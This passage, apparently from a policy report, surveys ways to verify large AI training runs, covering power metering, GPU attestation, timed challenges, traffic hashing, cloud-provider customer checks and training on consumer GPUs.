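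This is consistent with the high detection rates for facility metering. The bound uses only total energy and ignores how power changes over time, so undeclared training could stay within the energy limit and still be detectable from its pattern of power use. An observer who detected that pattern would know that training was probably under way, but would still have only a loose estimate of its size.

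### What the sensors could reveal about models

Operators have good reason to worry about probes on their chips, because the signals that identify a job can also reveal its contents. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several studies in which researchers used physical signals from a chip to recover a neural network's design or parameters. In other studies, researchers reconstructed users' text from information about which parts of a mixture-of-experts model processed it.

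These attacks used various signals, and they do not show that a coil around a power cable would reveal as much. A verifier can still reduce the risk by collecting less data. Taking 38,000 readings a second identified jobs almost as well as taking 10 million, so the verifier has little reason to record at the higher rate. The sensor could also calculate its 30 features on the spot and delete the original readings, although the operator would want proof that it had deleted them.

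A building meter reveals much less about a model, but it can still help a competitor estimate the model's size. Anyone who knows the time per step, the number of chips and their approximate speed can estimate the FLOP in each step. Dividing that by 6 gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch. A competitor with a good guess at the batch size could then estimate the number of parameters.

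Cloud companies treat their buildings' power use as commercially sensitive, according to Vercellino and colleagues. That secrecy makes it hard for outside researchers to test facility metering on real data.

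## Checking GPU use when the operator is not trusted

Readings from a chip's own counters reach the inspector through software that the operator controls. An operator who wanted to hide a training run could instead send readings recorded while running a chatbot, and even a perfect classifier would then label the run as inference. Kimpson notes that a power probe, by contrast, can work without the operator's cooperation.

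A cloud company checking its customers can usually trust its own readings, because a customer who rents a server usually controls only the programs on it. But the company controls everything from the operating system down, so it could falsify the readings to hide a training run from a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their classifier works against such an operator only if the hardware protects the readings.

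An outside verifier, such as a regulator or inspector, could have the chips sign their readings, time the chips on test problems, or record the traffic entering and leaving the cluster and re-run samples of the work.

### What a chip can sign today

To sign a message, a chip processes it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one. Nvidia already builds such a key into the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the system by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip, because Nvidia has published few details. In outline, a check works like this:

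1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into tiny fuses on the chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can read it.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks Nvidia's signature on its main firmware, the low-level software that runs inside the chip, before running it.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts this number in a report on its identity and firmware, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the one in the fuses.
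5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. An old report would contain the wrong number.

Attestation shows a verifier that a chip is a genuine H100 running firmware that Nvidia approved, but not what job the chip is doing. According to Monfared and colleagues, the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

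For signed telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari want the monitoring software to read the counters through a path that the operator cannot interfere with, and to sign the readings together with fresh random numbers. The software's start-up would also need to be verified, because otherwise an operator could swap in a classifier that labels everything as inference.

### Confidential computing

Attestation is mainly used for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. The CPU encrypts the customer's part of its memory, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they send each other. The CPU also signs a hash of the software that the customer's system loaded at launch. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data changes.

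Attestation can let a verifier check that a server started the software package its operator declared. But an ordinary AI package can either train a model or run one, depending on the files it opens later. The check would therefore confirm that the job is permitted only if the package can do nothing except permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this use of attestation as still needing research and development.

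Confidential mode also limits what a verifier can see. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that this mode disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools so that they cannot leak protected data. An inspector therefore could not use them to examine a few seconds of a suspicious job. The mode barely affects energy use, so a power probe should still work, though Asad and Grunseid did not test one.

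Until recently, confidential mode also supported too few GPUs for serious training. The H100 system that Gu and colleagues studied supported only one GPU at a time. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have removed that limit within a server, and Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200s in confidential mode. Neither they nor Yin and Wang (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026) tested it across several servers, which a frontier training run would require. Yin and Wang also found that attestation on a B300 server does not cover the software that connects the GPUs to each other. A verifier can therefore confirm that the chips are genuine, but must trust the operator about where data sent between them goes.

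The mode hardly slows arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and sending instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a GPU one small program took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, which adds up when software sends thousands. A well-configured chatbot service lost only 1 to 3% of its speed, but a standard set-up could lose 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, because the GPUs must encrypt everything they exchange. That would add roughly ten days or more to a 90-day run.

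A bigger problem is that confidential computing protects customers from a different kind of attacker than the one a verifier faces, which is an operator who owns the chips and can work on them with tools for years. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used a much cheaper attack on the server's memory to extract signing keys and run GPU jobs outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation. Intel (2025), which made some of the affected processors, responded that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. A verifier cannot exclude them, though doing so may be reasonable for a cloud product.

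### Hardware built for verification

Other proposals would add hardware that also resists tampering by the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor would sign and encrypt records of the AI chip's work. Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages to produce a joint record of a job running on thousands of chips.

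According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such records could include the number of FLOP, hashes of the training data and evidence that the chip did not perform certain operations. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable itself by blowing fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and, ideally, signatures that a quantum computer could not forge.

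In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could replace some of this hardware, because they let someone prove a claim about a computation without revealing the data. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US policy institute IFP, describes such methods as still far too computationally demanding for AI.

The hardware is not ready either. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed guarantee processors and on-chip FLOP meters as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread enough between 2032 and 2034. Adapting the counters on existing chips would be quicker, but these are the easiest to tamper with because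 Nvidia designed them for debugging.

### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues tried to check GPU use without trusted hardware. They assume that the operator may have tampered with both the computer and the GPU, so the verifier sends the GPU a problem and times the answer. If another job is using the GPU, the answer should arrive late.

| Challenge | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer |
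|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until a hash meets a target | Jobs competing for memory and general-purpose units |
| Sequential puzzle | Carry out a long chain of squarings, each using the last result | Jobs on the general-purpose units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Jobs on the tensor cores |
| Memory test | Calculate hashes using data stored earlier in GPU memory | A job so large that it pushes the data out |

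For the three kinds of puzzle, the verifier sets a minimum rate and applies this rule:

accept if average time per round ≤ 1 ÷ minimum rate

If the minimum rate is 0.5 rounds per second, the GPU must average two seconds or less per round. The verifier also checks that each answer is correct and subtracts an allowance for network delay.

Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Multiplying two of the 32,768 × 32,768 matrices used in the H100 tests takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or at least 0.07 seconds on an H100. To check the result, the verifier multiplies a random vector by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies the same vector by the claimed product, and compares the two results. Five such checks need about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the full multiplication.

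The rule still needs work. Hash and matrix puzzles involve a search, so the time to solve one varies a lot by chance. Even the average time over 100 puzzles typically varies by about 10%, and a GPU working at exactly the minimum rate would fail about half the time. The published procedure also leaves wrong answers out of the average, so a verifier would need a separate penalty for wrong or missing answers.

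Monfared and colleagues found that a busy chip responds later. When they ran language models alongside the puzzles on an H100 and an older Nvidia T4, larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 GB of random data as the challenge, an H100 responded more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the data was in its own memory than when it had to fetch the data from the host computer. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory and visibly slowed the responses.

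A GPU can pass that test and still do other work. On an 80 GB H100, the challenge leaves 20 GB free. That is enough to train a model with about 1.1 billion parameters at the 18 bytes per parameter given earlier, before counting activations. A thousand such chips would have 20 TB free between them, so passing the test on every chip does not rule out a large training run.

A late answer does not reveal which job caused the delay. Every competing job in these tests was a language model running inference, so the tests did not measure how training would differ. Comparing delays across types of puzzle might show which circuits are busy. A delay only on matrix puzzles would suggest AI, but it would not separate training from inference, because both use the tensor cores. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for specific chips or calculate detection and false-alarm rates.

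Timed challenges seem better suited to an agreement that certain chips must stay idle, because a GPU that keeps solving demanding puzzles at full speed has little capacity left for anything else. However, this wastes electricity, and running the puzzles continuously noticeably slowed permitted work on the same chip. The memory test barely affected speed or power, but it took up most of the memory.

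A verifier also needs to know which chip produced a response. Monfared and colleagues propose using rounding errors, which differ slightly between GPU models, as a fingerprint. This identifies the model but not the individual chip, so the response could come from another GPU of the same model elsewhere.

### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can check the chips' results instead of querying the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this might work. The operator declares what its chips did, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats parts of the work. Ideally, that data centre tells the verifier only whether the results match.

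*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning and inference into blocks and records hashes of the data at their boundaries, so a customer can recompute any block without repeating a training run from the beginning. The recomputed results have to match the originals only within a small tolerance, because different hardware or software can round numbers differently.

In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, one training step took about five seconds. Repeating 1,000 of 500,000 steps would take about 83 minutes on the same number of chips and require 0.2% of the original computation. The operator would also have to store the model's state, about 1 TB in this example, at the start of each block.

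A record can be reproducible and still be false if the operator invented it afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore adds constraints that a genuine record should satisfy. For example, training code should have the structure of training, and any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. The second constraint could expose a secretly trained model that a company serves openly. Re-running the model would reproduce its answers, but the company would have no valid training record to show.

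### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

The verifier also needs evidence that the declared work is what the cluster really did. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose collecting it from the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world:

1. A gateway on these cables calculates hashes of all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
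2. The gateway also removes places where the operator could hide messages. It overwrites adjustable fields in each packet of data and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields have to be random, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.
3. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres. The operator can check that the verifier receives nothing but hashes, and the verifier can check the gateway's work. Neither side has to trust the other's processors.
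4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure site, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

The number of samples needed does not depend on how much traffic there is:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^samples

If one record in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If only one in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%.

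Storing the traffic is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. For 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate 1,260 million GB of traffic a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The main weakness is that a secret training run would leave almost no trace in the gateway's hashes until someone tried to send the finished model out, because gradients stay inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues say that recorders on the internal network could help, and they plan to describe them in later work.

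Adding up the chip time that the declared work needs also puts an upper limit on how much secret training could have taken place. Suppose re-runs show that the declared work needed 95% of the time of 10,000 H100s over 90 days. Even at peak 8-bit speed, the remaining 5% could supply only about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the European threshold of 10^25. If the declared work accounted for only 90%, the limit would rise to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures assume that the chips do nothing else during declared work.

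Getting a model out unnoticed would also be easier than the design suggests. Because re-runs do not reproduce a model's answers exactly, the answers can carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could still hide about 0.1 bits. Across 200,000 GPUs, this would be 40 million bits per second, enough to export a 1 TB model in under three days. Exactly reproducible inference would remove most of this hidden capacity, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released software for it in 2026.

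Nobody has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design does not cover other cables or radio links out of the building, so guards or sensors would have to ensure that there are none.

### Choosing between the three

| | Signed readings | Timed challenges | Traffic hashes and re-runs |
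|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip maker, its firmware and the chip's physical security | Its own clock and its knowledge of the chip's speed | The physical security of the cluster and the site that does the re-runs |
| Cost | In today's confidential mode, 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training | Lost speed and power with puzzles, or most of the memory with the memory test | Storage, plus the computation for re-runs |
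| What the verifier learns | Identity and firmware today, possibly the kind and size of job later | Whether something else is using the chip | Whether declared work is genuine |
| What the operator has to expose | Very little about the model | Nothing about the model | Models, prompts and answers, but only to the secure site |

Re-running reveals the most about the work, but the operator must hand over its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares their possible sensitivity to that of nuclear weapon locations, and says that a trusted site might need new hardware or very strict security. Signed telemetry would expose much less, but the verifier would have to trust a company such as Nvidia, which issues the keys and keeps most of its firmware secret. A government might trust a company under its own laws, but not one based in a rival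 country.

None of these methods can find undeclared hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues say their design does not cover it. A chip in a secret building sends the verifier no signed reports, receives no puzzles and has no gateway on its cables. It could also help defeat the checks on declared GPUs by answering puzzles meant for them. A verifier would first need a reliable list of chips and their locations, and an operator with something to hide would have a reason to leave chips off it.

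## What cloud providers can see of their customers' jobs

A cloud company knows a great deal about the chips it rents out because it owns the machines, sends the bills and usually runs the network. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to check large AI customers on behalf of regulators, much as banks watch for money laundering. They interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collect the measurements needed for these checks, because they use them to make their services run better.

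### Five layers of information

Heim and colleagues divide what a provider could know into five layers. The outermost is the customer's identity: names, billing addresses, card details, and the devices and internet addresses people use to log in. Customers can fake much of this. The billing layer records the type and number of chips and the hours of use, which are hard to fake because the provider supplies the machines.

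The next two layers are measurements. Cluster data covers power and the traffic between servers, and node data covers how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can distort both, but doing so usually slows the job. The innermost layer is the job's own code and data. Providers normally look at these only with the customer's permission, to keep the system working, or when legally compelled.

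How many layers a provider can see depends on what it rents out. In a managed AI service, the customer sends prompts or uploads examples for fine-tuning, and the provider's software runs the job, so the provider knows what kind of job it is. With a virtual machine, the provider runs the software that simulates the customer's computer. A customer who rents a whole server without that software (a "bare metal" server) controls everything except the network outside it. A tenant who leases an entire hall may run the hall's internal network too.

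| Layer | Managed AI service | Virtual machine | Whole server | Leased hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billing | Model and amount of use | Chips and hours | Servers and hours | Space, power and months |
| Cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total power and outside connections |
| Node | Yes | Often | Difficult without the customer's help | No |
| Code and data | Within reach, but terms restrict access | Not normally | Not normally | No |

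(The middle two columns follow Heim and colleagues. The outer two are inferences from who controls the equipment, and contracts vary.)

The largest AI jobs, which concern regulators most, run on hardware with a single tenant, so providers tend to see less of them than of other jobs. Providers can still measure power, and when a customer rents whole servers, they can also see which machines exchange data and how much.

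### Checking a customer's declaration

Heim and colleagues suggest a process that starts with billing data and looks more closely only at the few customers who could be training a frontier model:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train such a model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because most providers specialise in a few configurations.
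2. It records examples of different jobs on each configuration, and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier.
3. It verifies the identity of every customer who wants a configuration on the list.
4. The customer declares what the hardware is for.
5. The provider compares the declaration with its measurements and investigates doubtful cases.

Suppose an animation studio asks for 2,000 H100s for 90 days to render a film. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could complete about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. A provider looking for runs of that size would therefore include this configuration among those it watches for.

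For the identity check, the provider could borrow enhanced due diligence from banking, which can include commissioning a report on a company's ultimate owners. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add a check on the customer's declaration, in which an auditor compares the stated line of business and intended jobs with company registers and accounts. An order for 4.3 million GPU-hours from a new film studio with three employees and no films, for example, would look suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald still rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a front company in a plausible business could pass it.

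The provider should also ask why a customer would choose H100s for rendering, since they have no ray-tracing cores. The reason may be innocent, such as a discount or a shortage of graphics chips.

Once the work starts, the provider can measure traffic on its network. Rendering causes little traffic between servers, but if the studio were instead training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, each copy of the model would send at least 140 GB about every 2.5 seconds. The provider could see that difference on bare-metal servers without opening any of the studio's files.

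Suppose that regular bursts of traffic appear for six hours. The studio might be simulating water for a scene, or training a small network to remove noise from its frames. The provider can ask, and it can also estimate the most computation the job could have done. In six hours, 2,000 H100s can do at most about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, even with 8-bit numbers, which is less than 1% of the European threshold. Bursts that continued for weeks would be more concerning. If the studio could not explain them, the provider could reduce the studio's share of chips, suspend the job or report it.

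### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

The service terms of Amazon Web Services (AWS), as updated in May 2026, ban customers from mining cryptocurrency and from letting their own users mine it. Customers must also give accurate information when they ask for higher usage limits, and supply material that AWS reasonably requests to check compliance. The section that applies to all services has no equivalent rule about training AI models. However, a studio that falsely said it needed more GPUs for rendering would break the rule on accurate information.

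AWS also offers GuardDuty, a security service that can detect cryptocurrency mining in a customer's account. According to the AWS security blog, it examines records of network traffic and looks for requests to domains associated with mining and for suspicious commands to the account. If the customer turns on deeper monitoring, GuardDuty installs small programs inside the customer's system that can recognise mining software as it runs. Customers have a reason to want this, because they are billed when an intruder mines on their account.

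Mining is easier to detect this way than training. A miner usually has to contact a mining network, often at a known address, whereas a training run can continue for weeks without any outside connection. GuardDuty's deepest checks also require the customer's consent, which a customer hiding a training run would not give.

Chip readings are a closer parallel. In a 2019 study cited by Rahman and Tajdari, Gangwal and colleagues used hardware counters and a random forest to look for covert mining. They predicted that miners might be able to evade detection, but only by giving up some profit.

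Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have analysed the jobs on their own clusters for business purposes and published the results. Sorting customers' jobs for a regulator would be quite a different task. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wrote in June of that year that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government. It described the companies' knowledge of their customers as informal awareness.

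### Shared, resold, changing and encrypted jobs

A provider can divide one server, or even one GPU, between several customers. Readings of the chip's power and temperature then reflect all their jobs combined. Sharing mostly obscures jobs too small to concern a regulator, because a very large training run needs whole GPUs to itself.

Resellers are more of a problem. A company that rents 2,000 GPUs and sublets them appears in the provider's records as one customer, whether it has one client or 200. Network traffic shows the provider which servers are working together but not who is using them. The provider could require resellers to identify their clients and pass on the same rules to them. AWS's mining ban, for example, also applies to its customers' users. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, could lead to a legal duty to check end users as well as buyers, according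 to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

A declaration can also be true only part of the time. Providers rent out some servers by the hour or even the second, and a customer with a longer lease can switch jobs at any time. If the studio rendered by day and trained a model for six hours every night, ten checks at random times would have a 94% chance of including at least one during training, though the classifier would still have to recognise the training.

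Confidential computing encrypts the customer's data and blocks detailed profiling tools, but it does not hide the bill, the power draw or the volume of traffic. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might also be able to use it to prove a single fact about a job, such as which dataset they used, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

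### Customers who use several providers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a provider's records cover only its own business. A customer could split a training run between providers so that each sees a total below the threshold. This is similar to structuring in banking, where a customer breaks a large payment into small ones to avoid a report.

Providers can still detect such a customer from the rate of computation. The table shows what each provider would see if a customer split a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP among them.

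| Division of the run | Total at each provider | Rate at each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider for 90 days | 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Two in turn, 45 days each | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Two at once, for 90 days | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s |

Using two providers in turn halves the total computation each provider sees but leaves the rate unchanged. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a limit on the rate, set low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Every provider in the table would see a rate at least six times higher.

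To stay below that limit and still finish in 90 days, the customer would have to use 13 providers at once. Each would need to supply only about 2,900 H100s running at 34% of peak speed, while Colossus 1 alone has more than 220,000 GPUs. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run, but many more than ten may be able to rent out 2,900 H100s.

A low limit also flags many innocent customers. Seferis and Fist's rule sets limits on the total computation the hardware could do, its rate, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that exceeds all three limits is labelled as training, and one that exceeds one or two is labelled as potentially training. The studio's 2,000 H100s exceed the limits on total and rate, so with fast links its film work would be labelled as training. A large chatbot service would probably trigger the rule constantly. Seferis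 and Fist accept such false alarms because few customers are that large and missing a dangerous run would be worse. They support the rule with reasoning and have not tested it on recorded jobs.

Their next step adds up each customer's jobs across providers, combining jobs that follow one another with jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. For this, providers would have to share several facts about every large job:

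- an identifier for the customer, which must be the same at every provider
- the start and end times
- the total computation and the rate
- the amount of data the job exchanges with other clusters

The identifier can be a code instead of a name, and the reports can go to a central body, so that competing providers do not have to show each other their records. But the totals will be wrong if the customer uses a different front company at each provider and the identity checks fail to link them.

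Providers could use the data exchanged between jobs to link those that run at the same time under different names. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers this possible but difficult unless providers share information. New training methods also need less frequent exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, combined its updates only once every 38 minutes. If the 70-billion-parameter model did the same, each copy would still send 140 GB at a time, or about 5,300 GB a day. Providers already meter traffic in and out of their clusters. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run needed to exchange almost no data.

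Avellar and Grunewald compare the necessary sharing to how US banks exchange warning signs of fraud. They also propose that providers report each large customer's computation twice a year. That might help establish afterwards who broke a rule, but a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports. An earlier proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim would give faster warning by having each provider count a customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at set fractions of the threshold. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* likewise recommends watching use below the threshold, partly to notice customers who split their work.

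### Privacy and commercial objections

Monitoring customers may conflict with the law and with their expectations of a cloud company. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that identity checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that monitoring customers' activity would be legally and commercially viable on the scale required, even with privacy-preserving techniques.

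Heim and colleagues reply that providers can learn the kind and size of a job without reading its content. They would limit the checks to customers with enough hardware for frontier AI, and providers could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a fairly strong answer for large training runs, because the customers are mostly big companies, and billing records and traffic volumes reveal little about any individual.

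Identity checks still collect personal details about owners and staff, whether or not the provider looks at the content of customers' jobs. Sending those details abroad is also legally risky, because the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country instead.

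The reply is also weaker for inference. Ansari notes that checking who sends huge numbers of small automated requests is harder than checking who rents a cluster, and that monitoring individual queries intrudes much more on privacy. Measurements that exclude content may not help much, because a harmful use of a model can use too little computation to stand out.

Usage measurements can be commercially sensitive even when they don't reveal the content of a job. The largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so they could use these measurements to learn when a competing customer started a training run and how big the run was. AWS promises in its terms not to use data about an individual customer's usage to compete with that customer's products. A wider reporting scheme would need a similar promise from everyone who received the data.

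Customers who dislike the checks can move to a provider in a country without them. The Carnegie Endowment describes a related argument against restricting Chinese companies' access to American clouds: the US government can learn something about what these companies are doing from their use of the services. If strict checks drove them away, American providers would lose business and the government would lose this information.

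A cloud company also has a conflict of interest when it develops its own models or has a close financial tie to the customer. Both sides then gain from a fast training run but not from reporting it. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases, including protection for whistleblowers and possibly direct inspections.

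## Consumer graphics cards, home computers and phones

The checks in the last section depend on a cloud company between the customer and the chip. A gaming PC involves no such company, because the same person owns the machine, runs it and pays for its electricity. Most monitoring proposals leave out consumer hardware. Whether that is safe depends on how much computation these devices could supply and how easily people could combine them.

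### The hardware and its speed

Gaming desktops usually have a separate graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. Most laptops and office PCs have a small GPU built into the same chip as the CPU. Workstations for engineers and film artists use cards with more memory. Game consoles also contain capable GPUs, but they normally run only software the maker has approved, so Sony or Microsoft already controls what kinds of job run on them.

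Apple rates the neural-network circuit in its A17 Pro, a 2023 phone chip, at 35 trillion operations per second. On paper, 57 of these chips match the 8-bit speed of one H100. But a phone overheats if it runs at full speed for long, and at the 18 bytes per parameter given earlier, a phone with 8 GB of memory can train a model of only about 440 million parameters.

Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, counts 11.2 million graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026. High memory prices have hurt sales, but eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly* reports 44.8 million cards shipped in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* puts PC GPU shipments in the second quarter of 2026 at 75.5 million, including the small GPUs built into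 other chips.

HotHardware's *Intel Arc Captures Discrete GPU Market Share Amid Panic Buying Spree* reports a forecast of 152 million graphics cards in use, equal to about three and a half years of sales at the 2025 rate. Their combined speed is much less certain, and in 2025 *Distributed and Decentralised Training* listed a precise estimate of it as future work.

The 5090's tensor cores can do about 210 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers if they add up the results in 32 bits, as training usually requires. The average card in use might be between a twentieth and a fifth as fast, though this is a guess, and many older cards have no tensor cores at all. Together, 152 million such cards would have a peak of roughly 1.6 × 10^21 to 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, equal to about 1.6 to 6.5 million H100s. That is not negligible, but it is well below Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents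 for the world's AI chips.

### What AI work home computers do

Most AI computing on home devices is inference. In September 2026 Nvidia introduced PAIR, a tool that lets an AI agent on one PC pass parts of its work to idle GPUs elsewhere in the house. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia PAIR utility joins every GPU in your home into a cluster* (2026) reports that it also works with recent Macs. People with more money can buy a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI. Nvidia (2026) describes running very large models on eight of these computers linked together.

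Owners can also rent out an idle card. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes several companies that send customers' inference jobs to home computers. The largest it mentions, Salad, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day and charges customers as little as $0.02 an hour. Running an RTX 4090, the 5090's predecessor, constantly costs $40 to $50 a month in electricity, so many owners would lose money at the lowest prices.

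Training at home mostly means fine-tuning small models, because consumer graphics cards have limited memory. A 5090 has 32 GB. Training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would take 144 GB, before counting activations. But the finished model takes up only 16 GB, and training extra parameters amounting to 1% of its size adds about 1.4 GB, so a hobbyist can fine-tune it on one card.

### Why most proposals leave them out

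The number of devices is the most obvious obstacle. Even if a regulator could run Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on all 152 million cards, the classifier would flag about 4.7 million harmless ones at its false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

Tracking consumer devices would also mean watching people in their homes. Reuel and colleagues warn that chip monitoring meant for the largest models could be used to surveil individuals who use their hardware legitimately. Even a gaming PC's power readings would show when its owner was at home and awake.

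Decentralised training also leaves regulators with no central body to inspect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes it from distributed training, which people often confuse with it. In distributed training, one company uses several data centres, so a regulator still knows whom to ask. In decentralised training, many people contribute hardware without central coordination. If such a network worked as intended, no single company could stop a run.

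Slow connections have been the main reason not to worry about this. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes wide-area networks as slow and unreliable, with GPUs scattered behind different institutions' firewalls. Home connections are worse, with a typical upload speed of 60 million bits per second according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, sending the 140 GB of gradients from the earlier 70-billion-parameter example would take more than five hours, after a training step of five seconds.

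### How many 5090s would supply 10^26 FLOP

Ignoring the connections for a moment, the sum is simple:

1. At 30% of peak, a 5090 delivers 63 trillion FLOP per second.
2. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each card completes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that gives about 50,000 cards.

That is fewer than one in 200 of the graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2026, although most of the cards shipped were slower models. Finishing in 90 days would take about 204,000 cards. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations would take only 5,000 cards running for a year.

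The hardware exists, but getting its owners to take part is harder. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Money can attract even more. Pearl is a blockchain whose promoters said it would turn mining into useful AI work. According to a preprint mentioned by Tom's Hardware, it ran the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s. A 3090 is about a third as fast as a 5090, so this was roughly twice the computing power calculated above.

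Pearl's chips were multiplying random matrices and produced no useful AI results. A detector that looks for matrix arithmetic might well have labelled this work as AI, which makes Pearl an awkward case for workload classification. Pearl also provides little evidence about training, because miners hardly need to communicate with each other.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers who train over the internet let the copies of the model drift apart for a while instead of exchanging gradients after every step:

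1. Each participant starts with the same model and trains it alone for many steps on different data.
2. It calculates how far each parameter has moved since the start.
3. It compresses these changes and sends them to the others.
4. Everyone averages the changes, applies the result and starts again from the same model.

Exchanging after 500 steps instead of one cuts the traffic by a factor of 500, and compression cuts it further. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant train for 30 steps and then send only one change in every 64, choosing the largest. Each change sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its parameter, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed change. Together, these savings made the message 146 times smaller. Each participant stored what it did not send and added it to later rounds, so small changes were not lost.

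For a model with 72 billion parameters, one message shrinks from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with download speeds limited to 500 million bits per second. But downloading 20 such messages in 70 seconds requires about nine times that speed, so the limit may have been 500 million bytes per second instead. If so, the participants had far faster connections than most homes.

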